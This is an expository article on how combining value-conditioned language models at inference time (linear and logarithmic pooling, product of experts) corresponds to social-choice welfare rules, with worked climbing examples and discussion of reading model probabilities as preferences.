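# How Combining Language Models at Inference Time Makes Social Choices

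## Value-conditioned models and the ways their outputs are combined

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text and then picking one. When several models are combined, each computes its own probabilities, a fixed rule merges them, and the system picks from the merged distribution. Machine learning researchers call this ensembling and mostly use it because the merged model makes fewer mistakes than the individual models.

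Suppose the combined models differ in values rather than skill, with one favouring respect for a user's choices and another favouring the user's safety. On some prompts these values will conflict, and the merging rule will determine which gives way and by how much. A developer who picks a merging rule therefore picks between values, even if they chose the rule only for its benchmark score. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how a group's separate preferences turn into one decision, have long examined close relatives of these rules, one of them since the 18th century.

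### From a prefix to a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Umbrella", in an example from Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, might consist of "um" and "brella". The model takes in a prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has generated so far, and computes a raw score for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. This score $s_v$ is the token's logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities:

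$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_w \exp(s_w)}$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "umbrella" is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given "um".

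There is more than one way to pick. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of the methods, distinguish greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, from sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. (Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable whole answer, since a good first token can lead into a poor continuation.)

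Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the exponentiation. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about .67, .24 and .09. At temperature 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become .87, .12 and .02. At temperature 2, the probabilities flatten to .51, .31 and .19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding; as it grows, the distribution approaches one in which every token is equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, as Jo points out, so for a single model it affects how often the most likely token appears but not which token that is. When several models' probabilities are added together, however, temperature can change which token is most likely.

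### How a model comes to favour a value

A value-conditioned model is a language model that favours one set of values because of its training or its prompt.

The training route usually starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward function $r(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$ for, say, harmlessness. Training looks for a model with a high expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

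$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals; with $\beta = 0.5$, about 7.4 times. Real training only approximates this solution. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used the recipe to make three models from one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, tuning them separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

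Prompting requires far fewer resources. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) puts a description of a value before the task, for instance "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a line on status and control. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), naming the value in the prompt raised a score for value-aligned responses from 0.57 to 0.83.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning works better depends heavily on the starting model. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to induce fifteen values, from empathy to deception, in eight open-weight models. They then had the models write about political issues and used another language model to label the values in the text. For the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, the target value appeared in 2.7% of answers by default, 3.9% after fine-tuning,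 53.8% with a prompt, and 56.4% with both. A prompt had almost no effect on the base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions (1.6%, against 1.9% by default). That version reached 18.7% only with fine-tuning and a prompt together.

The same experiments give some reason to be cautious about labels such as "the autonomy model". Inducing one value also brought out others. Creativity appeared with innovation, and justice with fairness. When the researchers tried to induce deception in post-trained models, transparency and accountability appeared most. So a value-conditioned model leans towards its intended value, sometimes weakly, and also towards values that were not intended.

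### Why anyone combines them

The main practical argument for combining models at inference time is that it avoids retraining. Developers can list the objectives that matter, usually only a handful, but users might want to weigh them in unlimited ways, and training a new model for every weighting is infeasible. Shi and colleagues therefore train one model per objective and apply the weights during generation. At each step, they multiply each model's logits by its weight, add the results, and take the top token. They derived this rule from the aim of maximising a weighted sum of rewards. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a 2026 position paper, builds a research programme on the same practical point, but adds that while some objectives may trade off against each other, others should act as constraints that no weighting can override.

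Models can also represent groups of people. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a large model works with a pool of smaller "community" models. In one mode, the large model takes the community models' comments as input one at a time and produces a distribution over answers for each. The aim is to match the spread of views in a real population.

These set-ups don't require a particular merging rule. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) put many of the options into one family controlled by a single parameter. At one end of its range, the merged score of a text is the lowest probability that any model gives it, and at the other end it is the highest. The product and the ordinary average lie between. They describe the lower part of the range as consensus-seeking, because a text that any one model gives zero probability keeps a score of zero, and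 the upper part as seeking coverage. In their tests on text generation tasks, the product consistently beats the average. That is a good reason to use the product for such tasks, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a model conditioned on safety should be able to block text that a model conditioned on autonomy gives a high probability.

### Utilities, rankings, lotteries and three welfare rules

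Social choice theory starts from what each party wants, which can be recorded in more or less detail. A utility is a number for how good an option is for a party. A ranking gives only the order of the options, not how strongly the party prefers one to another. Parties can also judge a lottery, which is a probability distribution over complete outputs, before an output is drawn. Lotteries suit language models rather well, since the models already respond at random. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that fairness may even be a reason not to give the same answer to a controversial question every time.

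Given utilities, three rules for choosing an option come up again and again:

- The utilitarian sum: choose the option with the largest total utility.
- The Nash product: choose the option with the largest product of utilities, each measured from the disagreement point, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement.
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst-off party does best.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) compares two outcomes for two parties, with utilities of (4, 4) and (2, 6). Both sum to 8, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but the products are 16 and 12, so the Nash rule selects the equal split. With three options, each rule can select a different one. Suppose the options are (1, 9), (3, 6) and (4, 4), with a disagreement point of zero. The sums are 10, 9 and 8, so the utilitarian rule selects the first. The products are 9, 18 and 16, so the Nash rule selects the second.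 The minima are 1, 3 and 4, so maximin selects the third. The rules differ in how much one party's gain can make up for another's loss.

A single formula, the power mean, joins them:

$$W_p(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average utility, which ranks options as the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to whoever is doing badly, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the family as one model with an adjustable concern for fairness. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a set of axioms that only the weighted version of the family satisfies.

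How often the choice of $p$ matters depends on the benefits being compared. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated scenarios in which three proposals would improve health care by different amounts for three groups. When each benefit could only be 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the Nash product disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. When the benefits were random numbers in the same range, they disagreed about 17% of the time. Where the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the Nash product's choice as the better compromise, although the sum tends to be the default in the research literature.

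The adjustable parameter in Chan and colleagues' family of merging rules is this same parameter $p$. If the models' probabilities for an output replace the parties' utilities in the formula, and the results are rescaled to sum to one, then $p = 1$ gives the average of the probabilities, $p = 0$ gives the average of the logits, and $p = -\infty$ gives the pointwise minimum. A developer who switches from averaging probabilities to averaging logits makes the same change as a welfare economist who switches from the sum of utilities to the Nash product. So far the match is only algebraic. It carries moral weight to the extent that a model's probability for an answer measures something like how well the answer serves that model's value, which needs a separate argument.

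### The precedent in ordinary preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on human judgements, is a well-understood case in which engineers in effect hold an election without intending to. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score for each response that predicts the comparisons. The developers then tune the chatbot towards high scores. The reward model typically follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

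Annotators disagree, however, and the reward model never learns who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the training then ranks responses by Borda count, a classic voting rule. The Borda count of a response $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. It is simply the average rate at which the response wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training stops improving when, for each response, the average win rate that the scores predict equals the average win rate in the data. The predicted win rate goes up whenever the score goes up. So the order of the scores has to be the order of the win rates.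 The result is exact only under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response whatever score it likes. (Part of the mathematics is old: Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity back to Zermelo.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. As an invented illustration, suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. Per hundred users, that is a total loss of 80 units and a total gain of 400, so the utilitarian sum favours showing it. But showing it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so the Borda count favours leaving it out. Borda gives little weight to how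 strongly people feel. Whether that's a fault depends on the case, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also found the effect with helpfulness and harmlessness, two values that developers care a lot about. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, and the one trained on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%. The model trained on the pooled data did so for 25.1%, a compromise between the two values that nobody had chosen.

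Data cleaning can change the voting rule. Before training, many developers replace the annotators' split votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose their aggregation rules openly, with the help of social choice theory, because otherwise they will use one without examining it. No rule is perfect. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method for merging rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. But the theory does show clearly how the rules differ. In one example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank the options A, B and C, and the same ballots make C the winner by Borda count, A by instant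 runoff (which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places), and B by ranked pairs (which builds its ranking from head-to-head majorities).

By 2026 this view of alignment had become common. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats modern alignment pipelines as preference aggregation systems and refers to "the hidden ballot in the loss function". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticizes RLHF for never directly addressing the social choice problem inside it, and looks for ways to build in objectives other than the utilitarian one. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh of Carnegie Mellon University prefer to postpone the choice of objective. They construct a small portfolio of models that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of welfare rules,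 and let people choose among the models.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) analyses agents that keep adjusting their answers while observing one another's. In one small case, a central agent strongly prefers one response and two others mildly prefer another. If each agent measures quality against a fixed standard, the strength of each preference counts, and the central agent's choice wins. If each agent measures quality against its neighbours' current answers, only the chance of winning a comparison counts. No preference can then count for more than a guaranteed win, and the other two agents' choice wins. The preferences are identical in both cases, and Vojnović notes that nobody explicitly chooses the rule for combining them.

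Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, studied single models that had to recommend one option to two people. In the main cases, two rules led to different recommendations: choosing the option with the highest total rating, and choosing the option that was best for the less satisfied person. When not told which rule to use, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus committed to one option in 93% to 98% of these cases. All three applied either rule without error when told which one to use, and they almost always asked the users first when told that the choice of rule was not theirs to make, so their silent choice doesn't come from an inability to see or apply the alternatives.

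### One case, four answers

An invented case makes the merging rules easy to compare. A user asks about a risky solo climb, and there are four possible answers: GO, GUIDE (go with a guide), TRAIN (train first) and STOP. Models A and B have near-identical prompts that favour autonomy. Model C has a prompt that favours safety. Their probabilities are:

| Model | GO | GUIDE | TRAIN | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
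| A (autonomy) | .38 | .35 | .22 | .05 |
| B (autonomy) | .38 | .35 | .22 | .05 |
| C (safety) | .01 | .08 | .14 | .77 |

If each model's most probable answer counts as one vote, GO wins. Linear pooling, which takes the arithmetic average of the probabilities, puts STOP first. Logarithmic pooling, which amounts to averaging the logits, puts GUIDE first. The pointwise minimum, which scores each answer by the lowest probability that any model gives it, puts TRAIN first. The question, the three models and their equal weights are the same in every case, so the choice of rule alone determines which answer the user gets, from "go" to "don't go".

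The numbers were chosen to make the rules give different results, so the example doesn't show how often they would differ in practice. Including two models with almost the same prompt was also a decision, though an easy one to overlook, and without model B the vote would be a tie.

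## Whether a model's probabilities can be read as preferences

In the climbing example, multiplying the three models' probabilities for each answer puts GUIDE first. Whether that is a utilitarian choice or a Nash bargain depends on what a probability measures. If a party's utility is the logarithm of its model's probability, the log of the product is the sum of the utilities, so GUIDE is the utilitarian choice. If utility is the probability itself, the same product is a Nash product with a disagreement point of zero, so GUIDE is the Nash bargain.

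Once a developer has settled on a welfare rule, treating log-probabilities rather than probabilities as utilities does change the answer. Under the utilitarian sum, using probabilities gives totals of .77 for GO, .78 for GUIDE, .58 for TRAIN and .87 for STOP, so STOP wins. Using log-probabilities gives −6.5 for GO, −4.6 for GUIDE, −5.0 for TRAIN and −6.3 for STOP, so GUIDE wins. Calling a rule "utilitarian" therefore specifies very little until the developer defines the utilities.

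### From rewards to probabilities

The best argument for reading probabilities as preferences starts from the exact solution for a model trained on a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The left-hand side is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become, on a log scale. The right-hand side is the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a number that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases a popular training method, DPO, on this equation. Anyone with a trained model and its reference model can use the equation to work out a reward for every answer.

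Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has quadrupled the probability of answer $a$ relative to answer $b$. Then the reward for $a$ exceeds the reward for $b$ by $0.5 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.69. The prompt's constant drops out because both answers share it. For the same reason, nobody can recover the constant from the model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same trained model if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. The probabilities can therefore show how much higher the reward is for one answer than for another, but not how high either reward is.

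Dividing by the reference model's probabilities can greatly change how the options rank. Suppose that training rather than prompting had produced the three climbing models, from a reference model that gave GO .20, GUIDE .50, TRAIN .25 and STOP .05. Model A gives STOP its lowest probability, .05, but training left that probability unchanged, while it lowered GUIDE from .50 to .35 and TRAIN from .25 to .22. According to the equation, A's reward is highest for GO, second highest for STOP and lowest for GUIDE, which A still outputs 35% of the time.

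In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) produced an extreme version of this gap. They trained a small model to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start) from invalid ones. On new graphs, the log-ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of pairs. Yet the model could not generate a single valid route, so its raw probabilities were no use for finding one.

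When several models share a reference model and a $\beta$, the link also holds for merging. Averaging their logits gives the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(\bar r/\beta)$ and rescaled, where $\bar r$ is the average of their rewards. This is exactly the model that the same training would have produced from the average reward. Shi and colleagues rely on this fact, and *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proves it for any set of weights. So logarithmic pooling is utilitarian about rewards, except that it maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, which gives an advantage to whatever the reference model already favoured. With the invented reference model above, STOP has by far the highest total reward, but the logarithmic pool still puts GUIDE first because the reference model gave GUIDE ten times the probability of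 STOP.

### Leaving out the reference model

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat log-probability as the utility that a network implicitly maximises. Their main reason is that pre-training adjusts a language model to maximise the log-probability of its training text. They also draw on active inference, a theory on which an agent predicts, and so in a sense favours, the outcomes it aims to bring about. When utilities are defined this way, their weighted sum, converted back into probabilities, is the logarithmic pool. The paper also proves when every member of a pool can gain from joining it.

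The training loss seems like a weak basis for inferring preferences. It measures how well a model predicts text that other people wrote, and a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance need not want rain. Rafailov and colleagues make a related point in the DPO paper: a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Reading log-probabilities as preferences is more plausible when a prompt or later training has turned the model's predictions into recommendations. Even then, the log-probability of an answer is, up to a constant, its reward divided by $\beta$ plus the log of the reference model's probability, so it ranks answers by reward alone only if the reference model gives them all the same probability.

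*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each member of a group with a language model that is fine-tuned on, or prompted with, that person's views. It uses log-probability as the person's utility when choosing a single consensus statement, but probability when choosing a lottery over statements, because the Nash product needs non-negative utilities and the log of a probability is never positive. This switch is mathematically convenient, but probability also has a natural meaning as a utility, because a person's expected utility from a lottery is then the chance that a draw from the lottery and a draw from the person's model are the same text.

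Both readings penalise longer statements. If a model gives every token of a 100-token statement a probability of 90%, the whole statement has a probability of about 0.00003. Adding another equally predictable token cuts that by a tenth, whatever it adds to the meaning. Researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens to avoid this.

Single tokens are harder to interpret than whole answers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works through the derivation one token at a time. After ideal training, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in the value expected from the rest of the answer. "Yes" could therefore have a high probability at the start of an answer because good continuations follow it, even if the word itself earns no reward. Over a complete answer, the expected values cancel except for one that depends only on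 the prompt, so the total is again the reward, apart from that term.

### Units of welfare

Each welfare rule is indifferent to some rescalings of the utilities and sensitive to others:

- The utilitarian sum selects the same option if someone adds a constant to one party's utilities, or multiplies everyone's by the same positive number. Multiplying only one party's utilities can change the choice.
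- The Nash product selects the same option even if someone multiplies one party's utilities by a positive number. Adding a constant is also harmless if the disagreement point moves with it.
- Maximin selects the same option if all parties' utilities go through the same increasing transformation. Adding a constant to one party's utilities can change the choice.

The prompt's unknown constant is therefore harmless when a system adds log-ratios, but it is a problem for maximin. Finding the worst-off party requires comparing the parties' levels, and the equation gives only differences.

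Temperature divides a model's logits, so on the log reading it divides that model's utilities (and adds a constant that doesn't affect the choice). Changing every model's temperature by the same factor is like switching from metres to feet, and the choice stays the same. Changing one model's temperature alters how much its gains and losses count relative to the others'. For example, halving only model C's temperature doubles its utilities and moves the choice from GUIDE to STOP. On the probability reading, temperature raises each probability to a power, which isn't a change of units, so even a shared change can affect the choice. With all three climbing models at temperature 2, linear pooling puts GUIDE first, at .265 against .257 for STOP.

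The training penalty has a similar effect. If two developers train on the same reward, one with $\beta = 1$ and the other with $\beta = 0.5$, the second model's log-ratios are twice as large. To weigh the rewards equally, a system would have to multiply each model's log-ratio by its $\beta$, and developers don't always publish that number.

Correcting for $\beta$ only recovers the units of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with one more point of reward than another wins about 73% of comparisons between them. A point of reward therefore measures how reliably annotators pick one response over another, not how strongly they prefer it, which is why the Pell Grant information lost.

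Economists have argued about this kind of problem for decades. The standard argument for the utilitarian sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents it, the theorem assumes that:

- each person's choices among lotteries are consistent enough to fit the maximisation of some expected utility;
- society's choices are consistent in the same way and treat people symmetrically;
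- society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

Given these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of the individual utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit for the total. But each utility function only describes a person's choices among lotteries, and the same function multiplied by ten describes the same choices. Treating people symmetrically requires a scale for comparing one person's gain with another's, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

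Kenneth Arrow thought no such scale existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". It also gives Amartya Sen's reply that a planner who ranks outcomes by how good they are for society may need comparable measures of welfare, even if a voting system can do without them. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider interpersonal comparisons the most promising way out of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

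A developer can put merged language models on a common scale by running them all at temperature 1 and training them all with the same $\beta$. This shared scale makes the sum easy to compute, but it is no reason to think that a one-point difference in log-probability matters as much to the party that wants autonomy as to the party that wants safety.

### How well the readings hold up

Dütting and colleagues studied auctions in which advertisers each bring a language model and bid for influence over a joint advertisement. They needed to know which merged distributions an advertiser would prefer. Suppose an advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of .6 and .4. A merged distribution of (.5, .5) is closer to this than (.8, .2) is, but (.8, .2) gives more probability to the token that the model rates more probable. Dütting and colleagues concluded that the model's probabilities don't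 determine which of the two the advertiser would prefer. They assumed a preference only when both distributions differ from the model's own in the same direction for every token, and one differs by less. For example, they assumed that this advertiser would prefer (.7, .3) to (.8, .2).

Both utility readings favor (.8, .2) over (.5, .5). The expected probability is .56 for (.8, .2) and .50 for (.5, .5), and the expected log-probability is also higher for (.8, .2). But both readings also rank (1, 0) above every other distribution, including the model's own, (.6, .4). If the party instead wants what the training objective describes, which is reward minus the KL penalty, then (.6, .4) is the best distribution, and (.5, .5) beats (.8, .2) because its KL divergence from (.6, .4) is smaller, at .02 against .09. The answer therefore depends on whether the randomness in the model's output is part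 of what the party wants or a side effect of the penalty, which can't be determined from the probabilities.

Another test is whether a model's probabilities match what people say they like. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five other statements from 1 to 5. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model one person's opinion, presented each statement as a paraphrase of it, and recorded the statement's average log-probability per token. They computed the rank correlation between these five averages and the person's five ratings. The correlation was lower when they supplied only the last quarter, half or three quarters of the opinion, but they call even the full-text correlation "still somewhat low".

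This support is weak because it covers one topic and one fairly small model, and a ranking of five statements is noisy. The scores also aren't compared with a reference model's, so a statement can score well just by being fluent. And since the correlation is within each person, it doesn't show whether a given gap in score means as much for one person as for another, which both the sum and maximin require.

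Blair and Larson also checked whether a prompt changes the probabilities of the relevant words. They compared a model given a user profile, such as "vegetarian", with the same model given an empty profile. For each token in a short passage, they measured the difference in log-probability between the two prompts, and how much that difference changed when they swapped one word for another, such as "chicken" for "tofu". The largest changes were at the swapped words, at 2.7 standard deviations above the passage's average for chicken and tofu, and 4.3 for spaghetti and pancakes with a "morning" profile. A Gemma model showed the same pattern.

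The result is encouraging, but the test is lenient. The swapped position is the only one where the two passages contain different words, so one would expect a peak there. The measure also ignores the sign of the change, so it shows only that the profile matters at that word, not that it favours tofu. Blair and Larson take the result as support for using log-probability as a reward, but they measured a log-ratio against a neutral prompt, which is closer to the quantity in the derivation than to the log-probability they later use.

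Raw probabilities do badly in larger tests. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that four 7-billion-parameter chatbots of the time gave the preferred answer a higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. With ideal training, the figure would typically have been above 90%. Even ideal training can leave the preferred answer less likely, because it multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the first. If 70% prefer it and $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.3, so an answer that started at odds of 1 to 10 would still be the less likely one. Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's order.

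Log-ratios are better evidence of preferences, but they depend on wording. Razin and colleagues compared them with ordinary reward models, which add a separate scoring layer to the same language model, and trained both on the same data. The log-ratios tended to rank answers less accurately than the reward models after paraphrase or translation, but did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. Training that raises the score of one phrasing can leave the score of another phrasing of the same advice unchanged, or even lower it. A party's measured utility for going with a guide would then depend partly on how the answer words that advice.

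The derivation also doesn't cover models that learn by imitating a group's writing, which is an obvious way to build a model that represents the group. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on human-written answers from a different source, and scored texts by the log-ratio against the original model. Every version scored the human answer above the original model's answer in nearly every pair. But none predicted well which of two answers people preferred in three preference datasets. Among answers of similar length, the predictions were no better than chance and sometimes worse, so people evidently don't always write the kind of answer they would like to receive.

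### Beliefs and values in one number

Model C might give STOP a high probability because it puts a high value on the user's safety, because its estimate of the risk of rockfall is high, or because refusals are common in its training data. A single number combines all of these, and separating them is difficult even in theory.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that merges its members' beliefs and, separately, their values, then maximises expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when every member, judging by their own beliefs and values, prefers another. They proved that only dictatorial rules for merging beliefs meet these conditions.

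Averaging people's beliefs and adding up their values separately can make a group reject an option that every member prefers. In an invented example, two people are deciding whether to go climbing. The first puts the chance of loose rock at 10% and would gain 1 if the rock is sound and lose 8 if it is loose, for an expected gain of 0.1. The second puts the chance at 50% and would gain 2 or lose 1, for an expected gain of 0.5. Both want to go. If the group averages their beliefs to get 30% and adds up their values to get a gain of 3 or a loss of 9, its expected result is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 9 = -0.6$, so it decides not to climb.

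Philippe Mongin extended the impossibility in 1995 to a more general theory of choice under uncertainty. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by requiring the group to respect unanimity only where its members agree about the probabilities. The group can then average both beliefs and values. This restriction seems reasonable, since the two climbers agree only because they disagree about the rock. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to respond to new evidence as a rational individual would. He proves that, given some mild further conditions, the group must then average values arithmetically and beliefs geometrically.

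Dietrich's rules do not directly support averaging logits, even though that method averages probabilities geometrically and, on the log reading, averages utilities arithmetically. The rules take beliefs and values as separate inputs and then compute an expected utility. A system that averages logits has only a mixture of the two, so it compromises on matters of fact in the same way as on matters of value. If model C overestimates the risk of rockfall, the right response is to correct the estimate, but a fair compromise between C and the other models would keep part of the error.

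### The people behind the models

Developers have reason to merge models fairly because they owe fairness to the people whose views or interests the models represent. This holds even if developers owe the models themselves nothing because models are not persons, which may well be true. But a fair merging rule benefits people only as far as the models represent them well. A rule that perfectly protects the worst-off model could leave the worst-off person with nothing if that person's model represents them poorly.

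The likeness will probably also be better for some people than for others. Blair and Larson's scores matched people's ratings better when the model had more of each person's opinion to work from, which suggests that people who write little, or write less fluently, would get worse representatives under the same rule. Blair and Larson name more faithful personal models as a priority, and they want groups to treat the resulting statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better.

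A model for an abstract value such as safety can't be checked against anyone's ratings until the developer says whose safety is at stake. If model C represents the climber's interest in staying alive, all three models represent the same person, and the aim is to work out what the climber would want on reflection. If it represents the volunteers who would have to carry out a rescue, the climber and the volunteers have competing claims, and the climber's wishes alone can't determine how much weight C should get.

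## Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

After choosing model C's weight, a developer still needs a formula to combine the models' predictions into one distribution. Most systems take a weighted average of either the probabilities or the logits.

Write $p_i(y)$ for the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$, and $w_i$ for the model's weight, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average:

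$$p_{\text{lin}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y)$$

Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric average and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$p_{\log}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\prod_i p_i(y')^{w_i}$$

A logit is a log-probability plus a constant, so averaging logits gives the same distribution as averaging log-probabilities, after exponentiating and normalising. The product of experts multiplies the probabilities without weighting them, then normalises the product.

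For GUIDE in the climbing example, linear pooling with equal weights gives (.35 + .35 + .08)/3 = .26. Logarithmic pooling takes the cube root of .35 × .35 × .08, which is .214, and divides it by the sum of the cube roots for all four answers, .641, to get .334.

| Rule | GO | GUIDE | TRAIN | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | .257 | .260 | .193 | .290 |
| Logarithmic pooling | .176 | .334 | .295 | .194 |
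| Product of experts | .072 | .491 | .340 | .097 |

The product of experts ranks the answers in the same order as the logarithmic pool, because it cubes the pooled probabilities and rescales them. This is the same as running the logarithmic pool at a temperature of one third.

### Closeness in two directions

Each average is the distribution that lies closest to the models' own distributions, for a suitable meaning of "closest". The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

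$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Each log-ratio is weighted by $P(y)$, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. Lee and colleagues derive logarithmic pooling from one direction and linear pooling from the other.

Suppose the system looks for the distribution $q$ with the smallest weighted divergence $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$. Because the weights add up to one, this expands to

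$$\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) - \sum_y q(y)\log\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\log}) - \log Z$$

The term $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at $q = p_{\log}$. In the opposite direction,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{lin}}\,\|\,q) + \text{constant}$$

and the minimum is at $q = p_{\text{lin}}$.

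The direction of the KL divergence determines which kind of mismatch increases it most. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$ is large when the merged distribution often produces answers to which model $i$ assigns almost no probability, so logarithmic pooling assigns little probability to any answer that one model rates very low. $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$ is large when the merged distribution rarely produces answers that model $i$ gives often, so linear pooling keeps some probability on every model's frequent answers.

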